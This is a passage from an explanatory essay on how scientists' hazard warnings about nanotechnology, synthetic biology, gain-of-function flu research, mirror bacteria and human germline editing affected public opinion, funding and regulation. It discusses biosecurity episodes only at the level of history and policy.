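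The comparison with asbestos was alarming, and major newspapers reported it. Regulators responded to the specific hazard. Later that year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reminded manufacturers that nanotubes might count as new chemicals, which they would have to submit for review before production. In 2013 the US institute for workplace safety recommended a very low limit on nanotubes in workplace air. Federal funding for nanotechnology rose in each of the two years after the study. The result concerned one shape of one material, and the researchers had identified which nanotubes to avoid, so officials could act on that hazard without stopping the field.

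### The fear of public fear

Many insiders had expected much worse. In July 2003, Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* called a public rejection like that of GM food the "nightmare scenario for scientists". *From Bio to Nano* found that similar speculation was widespread. This is the fear of public fear, in which scientists expect the public to panic and block a field, whether or not they have evidence that it will.

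The Dutch sociologist of science Arie Rip examined this expectation in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He used "folk theory" to mean a belief that guides people's actions and draws on some experience, but that nobody has checked systematically. One such theory was that the public greets a new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck". Colvin had told Congress that GM crops followed this path and that nanotechnology should learn from it. Rip objected that genetic engineering had critics from its beginning in the 1970s, so there was no early period of public delight.

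Mody adds that people who drew the analogy misunderstood the opposition to GM crops. They thought Europeans had mainly feared being poisoned, when distrust of companies and regulators mattered more. So they wrongly concluded that scientists could prevent a repeat by showing that nanoparticles were safe.

Rip called the result "nanophobia-phobia", meaning that nanotechnologists were afraid of a public fear that surveys could barely detect. According to Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, his most telling example was a widespread worry among insiders that a film of *Prey* would cause a backlash. One survey found that people who knew the novel had more positive views of nanotechnology than others, although they trusted its business leaders somewhat less. This is only a correlation, since people who like technology may be more likely to read a thriller about it. Rip had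 seen the same pattern in 1982, when chemists thought the public disliked chemistry much more than it did.

The fear still had practical effects, some of them useful. Mody thinks the 2003 act's provisions on social concerns were largely meant to counteract Joy and Crichton. Days after the signing, Philip Bond, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, said that dealing with such issues early made sense "as a business proposition". Universities and museums set up citizens' juries, evening classes and science cafés where people could question researchers. Spending on safety research more than doubled between 2007 and 2013.

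The government claimed to have spent $68 million on research into health and environmental risks in 2006. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, reviewed the projects and found that this figure was overstated by $55 million, though it also found $8 million of relevant work that the government had not counted. Such an exaggeration could damage trust more than admitting that little research existed.

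The fear also gave people a reason to say less. Some directors of nanotechnology centres reportedly worried that studying the technology's social effects would draw attention to risks and create a backlash. In 2006 an environmental group asked the EPA to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles as pesticides. Amazon and another retailer responded by deleting the references to nanotechnology from their descriptions of such products, and hardly anyone noticed.

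All this engagement and safety research can't explain why the general public stayed calm, although someone who still believes in the GM analogy could argue that it does. Half of the people in the surveys had never heard of nanotechnology, and the juries and cafés reached very few people. The engagement and research may have helped with the groups most likely to organise opposition, since Greenpeace was cautiously optimistic about the technology's environmental benefits. Members of the public who did take part were usually enthusiastic about what nanotechnology could do. Scientist Live reports that participants in parallel workshops in Britain and the United States concentrated on benefits, especially for energy. Robert Doubleday of Cambridge University found that participants in other discussions doubted whether anyone would identify the hazards and regulate the products properly.

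A better explanation is that Europeans had no grievance against nanotechnology like the one they had against GM food. They had found unlabelled GM soya in their food and saw no benefit to themselves. By contrast, they had chosen to buy the sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers and faster computer chips that used nanotechnology, and no single company became its public face as Monsanto had for GM crops.

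### Companies that did not report

Governments invited companies to disclose hazards voluntarily, and few did. Britain opened a reporting scheme in September 2006 for anyone who made, used or studied manufactured nanomaterials. In two years it received 13 submissions, two of them from universities. The EPA began a similar programme in January 2008. About 30 companies and trade associations sent in information they already had, and only four agreed to develop new safety data. A year into the programme, the agency estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

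Fear of a backlash may have kept companies from reporting, but they also had more ordinary reasons. Reporting took time, might reveal trade secrets and earned a company nothing. Many also believed they had no hazard to disclose. In an international survey of 82 companies and laboratories that produced nanomaterials, 43% said the materials they handled posed no special risks, and another 15% didn't know or lacked the information to say. Organisations that did see special risks were more likely to monitor their workplaces.

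When France made reporting compulsory, more than 600 organisations filed in the first year. The French rules covered distributors as well as manufacturers, so the total isn't directly comparable with Britain's 13, but the wider scope can't explain the whole gap. The French register also didn't provoke the public alarm that silent companies might have feared. Governments that want to know about hazards evidently can't rely on developers to volunteer the information, even when the public is paying little attention.

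### What happened to Drexler's programme

If the warnings stopped anyone's research, it was probably Drexler's. He argued in 2004 that leaders of the field had disowned his ideas partly because they feared public concern about the dangers would threaten their funding. They kept the word "nanotechnology", which he had made famous, and applied it to chemistry and materials science.

The drafting of the 2003 act gives this some support. The House version called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for building things with assemblers, including the main technical barriers and a likely timetable. The final version asked only whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. This is a much more limited process in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes. Chris Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing quoted by Rawstern (2003), said the act deliberately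 excluded it. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, more or less agreed. In Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Congress still ordered a study of safeguards against self-replicating machines, even though it had dropped the study of whether anyone could build Drexler's machines.

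But Modzelewski's reason was scientific, and scientists had been giving it for years. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that controlling a chemical reaction means guiding every atom near it, and that a machine's "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins piece by piece. Smalley replied that those machines work in water, which limits what they can make.

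Scientific doubts about Drexler also came before most of the public alarm. Toumey describes a 1996 profile in *Scientific American*, published four years before Joy's essay, that portrayed Drexler and his followers as comic eccentrics. By 2001 the government's nanotechnology programme was distancing itself from assemblers, which Toumey thinks protected it from accusations of spending taxpayers' money on fantasies. Officials could have wanted that protection even if Drexler had never mentioned any danger.

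But Smalley also objected to the warning itself. At the end of a published exchange in December 2003, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." His two motives are hard to separate, because self-replication was central to both the machines he thought impossible and the disaster he thought Drexler should stop talking about. In 2004 Drexler tried to separate the technology from the disaster. He and Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, and he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

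The most careful official judgment came from the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the government's programme. The review committee had to address only self-assembly, but it chose to consider molecular manufacturing too. It found that the calculations for molecular manufacturing used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build and whose performance nobody could reliably predict. The committee placed Drexler's work outside mainstream science and engineering but did not call the idea impossible, and it favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

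Given that judgment, the scientific reply is a convincing reason not to give Drexler a large programme, but a much weaker reason to remove a feasibility study from the act. Fear of alarm probably contributed to the removal, though the surviving explanations all come from people who took a side in the dispute. Even so, refusing to fund a speculative idea does not restrict research on it, since anyone with money and a suitable microscope could still try it. In 2008 Britain's engineering research council gave a grant to Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had publicly doubted Drexler's designs, to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom.

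## Synthetic biology and pathogen research, restricted through funders

Synthetic biologists expected the public to turn against their field, as many Europeans had turned against GM crops. Campaigners demanded a moratorium, but governments didn't impose one and most people never heard of the demand. Funding agencies stopped research only on a few dangerous viruses, and they did so without much pressure from voters.

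### The demand for a moratorium

In May 2006 more than 300 people met in Berkeley, California, for the field's second international conference, hoping to agree on rules for themselves as scientists had at Asilomar. Their draft statement, OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), clearly warned that DNA synthesis, the service that makes genes to order, would probably help someone produce a threat to people or the environment if companies did not change their practices. Only five of twelve companies in one survey systematically checked whether customers were ordering the genes of a dangerous organism.

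The drafters wanted better screening software and wanted every company to use it. They also encouraged researchers to avoid companies that didn't screen their orders. These were limits on selling DNA and would not have required any experiment to stop.

Campaigners objected anyway, and in ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology*, 38 organisations called on the scientists to abandon self-governance and join a wider public debate. *Nature*'s *Policing ourselves* (2006) counted 35. In their open letter, which Sciences Citoyennes republished, the organisations complained that Asilomar had pre-empted public debate and delayed proper regulation. The quarrel was therefore about who should make the rules, and the scientists would have faced it even if they had never mentioned dangerous orders. Few of the scientists thought secrecy was possible. ETC Group's *Backgrounder*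 (2006) quotes Tom Knight, a leading synthetic biologist at MIT, as saying that a dangerous technology could be kept secret or developed "faster and better than everyone else", and that only the second was a real option.

In the field's most famous announcement, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported in May 2010 that they had built a bacterium's entire genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of another species, which then reproduced. President Obama then asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review the field. Its report, *New Directions* (2010), concluded that the institute had not created life, because the genome was a variant of a natural one and needed a living cell to work. The commission found "no reason to endorse additional federal regulations or a moratorium", but recommended a risk assessment before anyone released synthetic organisms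 outdoors.

Darnovsky (2010), in *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology*, reports that 58 groups from 22 countries called this advice "deeply flawed". An essay published by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argued that the commission had leaned heavily towards development, and that releasing synthetic microbes was a good candidate for a temporary ban. The research had been announced as an achievement, not a hazard, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of disclosing hazards. But it shows that heavy press coverage and a president's attention do not always lead to a restriction.

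In 2012 the campaigners tried again with more support. According to Friends of the Earth's *Global coalition calls for oversight of synthetic biology*, 111 organisations endorsed the group's declaration, *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*. It demanded a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until governments had written rules specifically for them. Most laboratory work could have continued under strict containment, but the organisations wanted to ban any attempt to change the human genome or the microbes that live in the human body.

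Governments, meanwhile, were promoting synthetic biology. That November the British chancellor, George Osborne, repeated a prediction that it would "heal us, heat [us] and feed us", and his government included it among eight technologies it would help to commercialise. *Making synthetic biology public*, a 2014 post by the social scientist Brigitte Nerlich on Making Science Public, found almost no public debate about the field. Press coverage had peaked after the Venter announcement, and the online articles she looked at attracted few comments.

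### Why synthetic biologists expected panic

The sociologist Claire Marris, who had earlier studied Europeans' objections to GM crops, spent five years among synthetic biologists and the officials who supported them. She found among them the same fear of public fear that Arie Rip had found among nanotechnologists, and called it "synbiophobia-phobia". In *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (2015), she argued that this fear was the main reason institutions funded public engagement and research on ethics.

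Some of her evidence comes from official documents. In 2009 a British research council, the EPSRC, listed "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat to synthetic biology, and warned that they might obstruct research as they had with GM crops. In 2012 Marris and a colleague helped write the government's plan for the field. They persuaded the other contributors to rename a chapter called "Acceptability", and wrote in it that managing risks would not win broad support unless the products brought clear public benefits. But the printed version had a prominent new heading, "Public acceptability". Marris later heard people cite the plan as proof that public acceptability was a key obstacle.

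She also thought the institutions misread their own surveys. Hart Research asked Americans about synthetic biology four times between 2008 and 2013. In the last survey, 61% wanted research to move forward with more study of its effects, and 34% wanted a ban on research until people understood the risks better. Reading a short account of the benefits and risks made respondents slightly more negative, which counts against the view that opposition comes from ignorance. The pollsters seemed surprised that people could have concerns and still support the research.

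A third of respondents chose a ban, which is more hostility than Marris's argument suggests, but the question offered only two answers, so people who had thought little about the subject had to pick one. TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* gave people more time to think. Two British research councils commissioned it, and the organisers recruited 160 members of the public for a series of three workshops in each of London, North Wales, Newcastle and Edinburgh. By the third workshop, after about 13 hours of discussion, 129 were still attending. The organisers also interviewed 41 scientists, regulators, campaigners and others with a stake in the field.

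Participants found synthetic biology both exciting and scary, and their support was conditional. They were more comfortable with microbes that made drugs or fuel inside a closed factory than with microbes that cleaned up pollution outdoors. They assumed mistakes were inevitable and worried that pressure to publish would lead scientists to overlook risks. They repeatedly asked what the work was for, why scientists wanted to do it and what they would gain from it, what side effects it might have, and why scientists were so sure of themselves.

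Only the last two questions are about risk. Marris complains that institutions took the others as a request for scientists to advertise worthier goals, when participants wanted more openness about who sets the direction of research and who profits. Her example is Evolva, a company that used engineered yeast to make vanilla flavouring. When this became controversial in 2014, Evolva released a video in which a friendly scientist reassures a fictional consumer named Joy.

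Marris predicted that this approach had made conflict more likely once products reached the market. No conflict on the scale of the GM dispute has followed, so she may have overestimated the danger of reassuring people badly. Her main point, that synthetic biologists had little evidence the wider public would follow organised opponents, holds up better. They were right that such opponents existed, since 111 groups had signed a declaration against them.

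The fear also depended on which precedent people had in mind. *From “Experiments of Concern” to “Groups of Concern”* (2020) found that Americans who worked on governing the field usually compared it with recombinant DNA and the self-governance that followed Asilomar, while their British counterparts compared it with GM crops.

Security officials worried instead that terrorists would use the new methods to make weapons. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, considered this exaggerated, because biologists learn much of their skill by working alongside others and can't get it from published papers. They also thought the field's promoters had a reason not to object, because the claim that biology was becoming easy to engineer attracted money as well as making the field look dangerous. Marris and colleagues trace the concern with published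 research partly to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, which treated some experiments as risky in themselves.

### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in Rotterdam had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result with a hybrid virus. NIH funded both men, who wanted to warn that bird flu could start a pandemic naturally.

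Fouchier told *Science* that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Limits followed within months of this disclosure. In December 2011 a board that advised the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the work, a request it had never made before. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in research of this kind. The pause lasted a year, and scientists with US funding had to wait a little longer for new grant rules.

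Both papers appeared in full in the spring and summer of 2012. The board had changed its mind in March, after seeing revised versions and hearing more from the researchers. Fouchier had by then explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from the first reports. Even so, the board approved his paper by only 12 votes to 6.

The scientists' own results caused this dispute, and Fouchier's vivid description of them made it worse. There had been no laboratory accident, and COVID-19 was eight years away. This is therefore one of the better examples for people who fear that disclosure leads to restrictions. But keeping quiet in public would have achieved little, because the journals had the papers and the biosecurity board was going to read them. Fouchier could have avoided the dispute only by not publishing. The pause was a requested limit,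 though the researchers adopted it under pressure and probably hoped to avoid something worse. Most of the alarm came from security experts, newspaper editors and officials, and there was no public protest like the picketing in Cambridge in 1976.

### Three years without new funding

The dispute resumed in 2014, after safety lapses at American government laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had sent another laboratory a sample of mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the NIH campus also found forgotten vials of smallpox.

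In October the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered work that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. According to Francis Collins, who then directed NIH, the pause affected 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, and the other eleven stayed on hold. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to breed mice that could catch the disease, to use in testing treatments.

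The accidents, which the White House mentioned in its announcement, best explain the timing of the pause but not its scope, since none of them happened during the kind of experiment it covered. The scope came from an argument among scientists. In July 2014 a group that included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. Another group of scientists replied that such work was safe and already well regulated.

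Most of the people asking for limits didn't do these experiments. For the virologists who did, the pause was closer to backlash than the 2012 pause had been, because they hadn't asked for it and it covered coronavirus work that nobody had discussed in the bird-flu dispute. It also lasted much longer, until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of each risky proposal before funding.

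The pause may have stopped less research than it seemed to. In Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, the security researcher Filippa Lentzos recalls that many results appeared as soon as the pause ended, as if "work had continued in the background". This is only her impression, and private or foreign money, which the pause didn't cover, may have funded some of that work.

### The executive order of May 2025

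On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. They also had to suspend such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The previous administration had already written a stricter policy that was due to take effect the next day, and the order told officials to replace it.

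NIH asked its grant holders to identify any work that might qualify. By July it had told dozens of projects to stop all or part of their research, including tuberculosis studies that the researchers considered very unlikely to start a pandemic. The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed in September 2025 without one, so the suspension lasted longer than planned.

The trigger this time was the argument over the origin of COVID-19, rather than a new warning from a virologist or a new accident like those of 2014. To justify the order, the White House cited research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, some of which NIH had helped to fund. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. But many of the order's supporters believed that scientists had concealed the danger, whereas AI developers expect a backlash from disclosing it.

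The earlier warnings did not directly cause the 2025 order, but they did influence its wording. The order defines dangerous research by seven kinds of result, which closely follow a list that the US government adopted in March 2012, during the bird-flu dispute. That list drew on the National Research Council's 2004 report. Scientists had intended the list to identify experiments that deserved a closer look, but in 2025 politicians with a different complaint used much the same wording to suspend them.

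### The warning about mirror life

The closest recent case of early disclosure concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one of them, so their proteins are left-handed and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape both and spread through people, animals, crops and soil with little to stop it.

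Chemists at Purdue University pointed this out in 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, but hardly anyone pursued the point. Some scientists later saw mirror biology as a safety measure, since an organism with reversed chemistry might be unable to mix with natural life. In their 2012 declaration, the campaign groups objected that nobody understood mirror biology well enough to call it safe.

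*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how the scientists changed their minds. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the Venter Institute. The foundation then gave several researchers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a grant to work towards a mirror cell. The grant was three million dollars according to Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, and about four million according to Zadeh.

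The doubts started outside that project, with Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, was paying him to study biosecurity, and he began to suspect that nobody had examined the danger seriously. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't reassure him either. Adamala and Glass were eventually convinced too. Glass said he realised that his last 20 years of work "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

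The group worked on this privately for almost three years. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, NIH, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments to avoid surprising anyone. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would be safe. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may become longer-lasting drugs. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that this work continue, since it does not directly make mirror bacteria possible.

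The New York Times and the Guardian covered the warning, and then the story faded. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected a public outcry and was shocked when none came. Even at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris ten months later, most people at a talk on mirror life had heard of it only briefly or not at all. The warning contained some of the gravest language scientists have used about their own field, yet it caused hardly any public alarm, which may be because a danger at least ten years away is easy to ignore.

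Funders and international bodies paid more attention. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that "the creation of mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Scientists discussed mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester and at the US National Academies, which published a record of their workshop as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

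The foundations' refusals are research restrictions, since they deny money to a defined line of work, and the scientists requested them. Science seems to have lost little as a result so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. There is now less practical reason to build one. Researchers once proposed using mirror cells as factories for mirror molecules, but Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) explains that better chemical methods have made this unnecessary.

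### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Some researchers think the warning is wrong or will do harm. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas argues that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with natural ones and struggle to find food it could digest. The warning's supporters reply that some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no mirror form. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Researchers can't settle the dispute by making the organism.

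Alexander Titus, who serves on a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that mirror life distracts from measurable threats and is "starting to become the boy who cried wolf". He worries that politicians will stop listening, which would make later restrictions less likely.

Other objectors do fear restrictions. Ellington compares the warning to stopping the transistor because of what social media might one day do to young people, and asks, "What else are we preventing?" Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent ten years working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Zhu thinks it could make drug molecules more efficiently than current chemistry. Adamala wants the limit set at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly simple. Zhu answers that such a tool is far from a living organism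 and that a broad moratorium would be premature.

The requested limit could become backlash if it extended from mirror bacteria to mirror ribosomes. Almost nobody defends making mirror bacteria, so banning that would take little from anyone. A ban on mirror ribosomes would stop current work that the researchers believe has real benefits. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the warning, says a line just short of the final bad outcome would leave too little room for error. He also runs a company that studies mirror proteins, so he has a commercial interest in keeping the line away from simple molecules. That may make him more careful about what to spare, or less neutral. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes but could accept them if no one ever put one into a cell.

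The warning has also led to some research. Fady's organisation offers grants to scientists who can find out how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, without making anything close to a mirror bacterium. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life.

Governments have done much less. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* at the end of July that governments had not yet set out any policy on mirror life, and that few non-specialists knew about it. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit publicly to never making mirror life and to work with China on preventing it. They advise openness because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, and secrecy would make rival countries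 suspect each other.

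## Human gene editing and gene drives, where limits stayed narrow

Biologists who agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria still disagree about which experiments leading up to them should be given up. The scientists who warned about human gene editing in 2015 had less to argue about, because doctors and lawmakers already distinguished changes that a child would inherit from changes that affect only the patient. Congress blocked American trials of inherited changes later that year. Gene editing that affects only the patient has since gone from early trials to an approved medicine.

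### Body cells and embryos

Most gene editing in medicine is somatic, meaning it changes a patient's cells other than eggs or sperm. For example, doctors can take blood stem cells from someone with sickle-cell disease, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. The patient can consent, and their children do not inherit the change. Germline editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so descendants who never agreed to the edit can inherit it.

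An edited embryo is also harder to check. The editing enzyme may cut the wrong stretch of DNA, or the embryo may divide before the edit is complete, which leaves a mixture of changed and unchanged cells. Laboratories can test only some of the cells, so a mistake might go unnoticed until after the birth, or for years.

Many countries limited human germline modification before the warnings of 2015, so those warnings can't have caused these limits. Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues (2015), in *Don't edit the human germ line*, counted about 40 countries that discouraged or banned it, including 15 of 22 in western Europe that prohibited it. In the United States, the NIH committee that Paul Berg had asked for in 1974 refused to consider proposals for germline modification, and a 1996 law barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos.

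### The warnings of March 2015

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of the scientists who turned CRISPR into an editing tool, gathered leading researchers in Napa, California. The method had become cheap and easy to use, and there were rumours that someone had already tried it on human embryos. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised Asilomar, took part. The group's warning appeared in *Science* on 19 March, a week after *Nature* published the one by Lanphier and colleagues.

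The *Nature* warning asked scientists to agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells, and suggested a voluntary moratorium. Edward Lanphier wanted "a halt on anything that approaches germline editing in human embryos", according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015) opposed only attempts to produce a baby while scientists and governments discussed the implications. It supported continued laboratory research, partly to learn how often the enzyme cuts in the wrong place. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* called its tone "more permissive".

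Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, which was testing edited immune cells as a treatment for HIV. He and his co-authors all worked on somatic editing, and they wrote openly that a public outcry over embryos could hinder it. Polcz and Lewis (2016), in *CRISPR-Cas9 and the non-germline non-controversy*, think Lanphier's group was deliberately distancing its own work from embryo editing. The group's worry had some basis, since a patient's death in a 1999 trial had set gene therapy back for a long time.

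These developers also feared public fear, which gave them a reason to speak up. Unlike the signatories of Berg's 1974 letter, Sangamo gave up nothing by asking others not to edit embryos. Two members of the *Science* group, Doudna and George Church, had commercial interests too, having co-founded a company to develop gene-editing treatments.

In April a Chinese team published the first experiment in editing the genes of human embryos. The team used embryos fertilised by two sperm, which could never have become babies, and reported serious technical obstacles. According to Polcz and Lewis, the journal's editors meant the paper as a call to rein in the technology. The subject would have become public in April even if the American scientists had kept quiet in March.

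### The US budget clause

On 17 June 2015 a House spending bill included a clause to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from evaluating embryo editing, and Congress passed a version of it that December. Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the FDA, and may normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic change and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. This blocked clinical trials, but Congress did not make embryo editing a crime, and privately funded laboratory work stayed legal.

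The bill came three months after the scientists' warnings, but Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, attributes the debate around it to the Chinese experiment. The House was also considering a different technique, mitochondrial replacement, which helps women avoid passing on diseases carried in the mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell's energy. Doctors put the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits a little DNA from a third person. The bill ordered the FDA to set up a committee that included religious experts to review a report on the ethics of mitochondrial replacement. Politicians with these ethical concerns might well have acted on the Chinese paper even if Doudna's group had written nothing.

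The clause mostly matches what the scientists had requested, since in both warnings they opposed making edited babies. But it also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which they hadn't asked to stop in either warning. Lanphier and colleagues had praised the public consultations before Britain legalised the technique that February. In July 2025 British doctors reported that eight babies had been born after its use. American clinics still can't offer it, so this part of the clause fits the definition of backlash.

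The clause has also lasted longer than the discussion that Baltimore and colleagues had in mind. It expires with each year's spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it on 4 June by bipartisan agreement (Center for Genetics and Society, *What Rider?*). The House included it again in the 2027 spending bill passed in June 2026. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) note that such research seldom reaches the stage of an FDA application, and suggest that the clause could be a step towards tighter limits.

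### He Jiankui and the calls for a moratorium

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had been born that autumn. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already barred implanting an edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty. A court convicted He of practising medicine illegally. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. In March 2021 a new criminal law took effect that punishes implanting edited or cloned embryos with up to seven years in prison. China was responding to He's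 experiment, so the law can be explained without any warning about hazards. The new crime was also narrow, since Chinese laboratories can still edit embryos that nobody intends to implant. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He has returned to gene-editing research without government support.

Few Americans seem to have concluded that all embryo editing was wrong. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC the month after He's announcement, about seven in ten favoured using it to prevent a child from inheriting an incurable or fatal disease. Most opposed using it to change traits such as intelligence.

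In March 2019 specialists from seven countries, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) notes that they also wanted an international framework to govern the technology. They suggested that countries promise not to allow clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for themselves. The proposal exempted laboratory research and somatic treatment. Doudna did not sign it, and governments did not adopt it. In 2020 an international commission instead set out conditions under which germline editing might become acceptable.

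Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy renewed the call for a moratorium on germline editing in May 2025, this time for ten years. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also recommends stronger national bans, no funding or academic credit for unauthorised work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment. In it, Bruce Levine of the University of Pennsylvania said that scientists lacked the tools to make germline editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The alliance had been part of the 2015 warning in *Nature*, and it still feared that a premature attempt would damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole.

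The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), and it did not deter everyone. That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced the Manhattan Project, a company to edit human embryos. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to announce such plans publicly, and quoted Tie as wanting to work "in the light, with transparency". Two others, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were considering similar work. In November the three organisations responded to these commercial efforts by repeating their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

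Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. She blamed a conflict between its founders, according to Undark (2026), although the press release for her next company, Origin Genomics, called the closure a "constructive conclusion". Origin aims to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases and to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. State "Right to Try" laws let some patients have treatments that the FDA has not approved. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* says Tie hopes to use these laws to avoid the federal prohibition, but no court has endorsed that plan.

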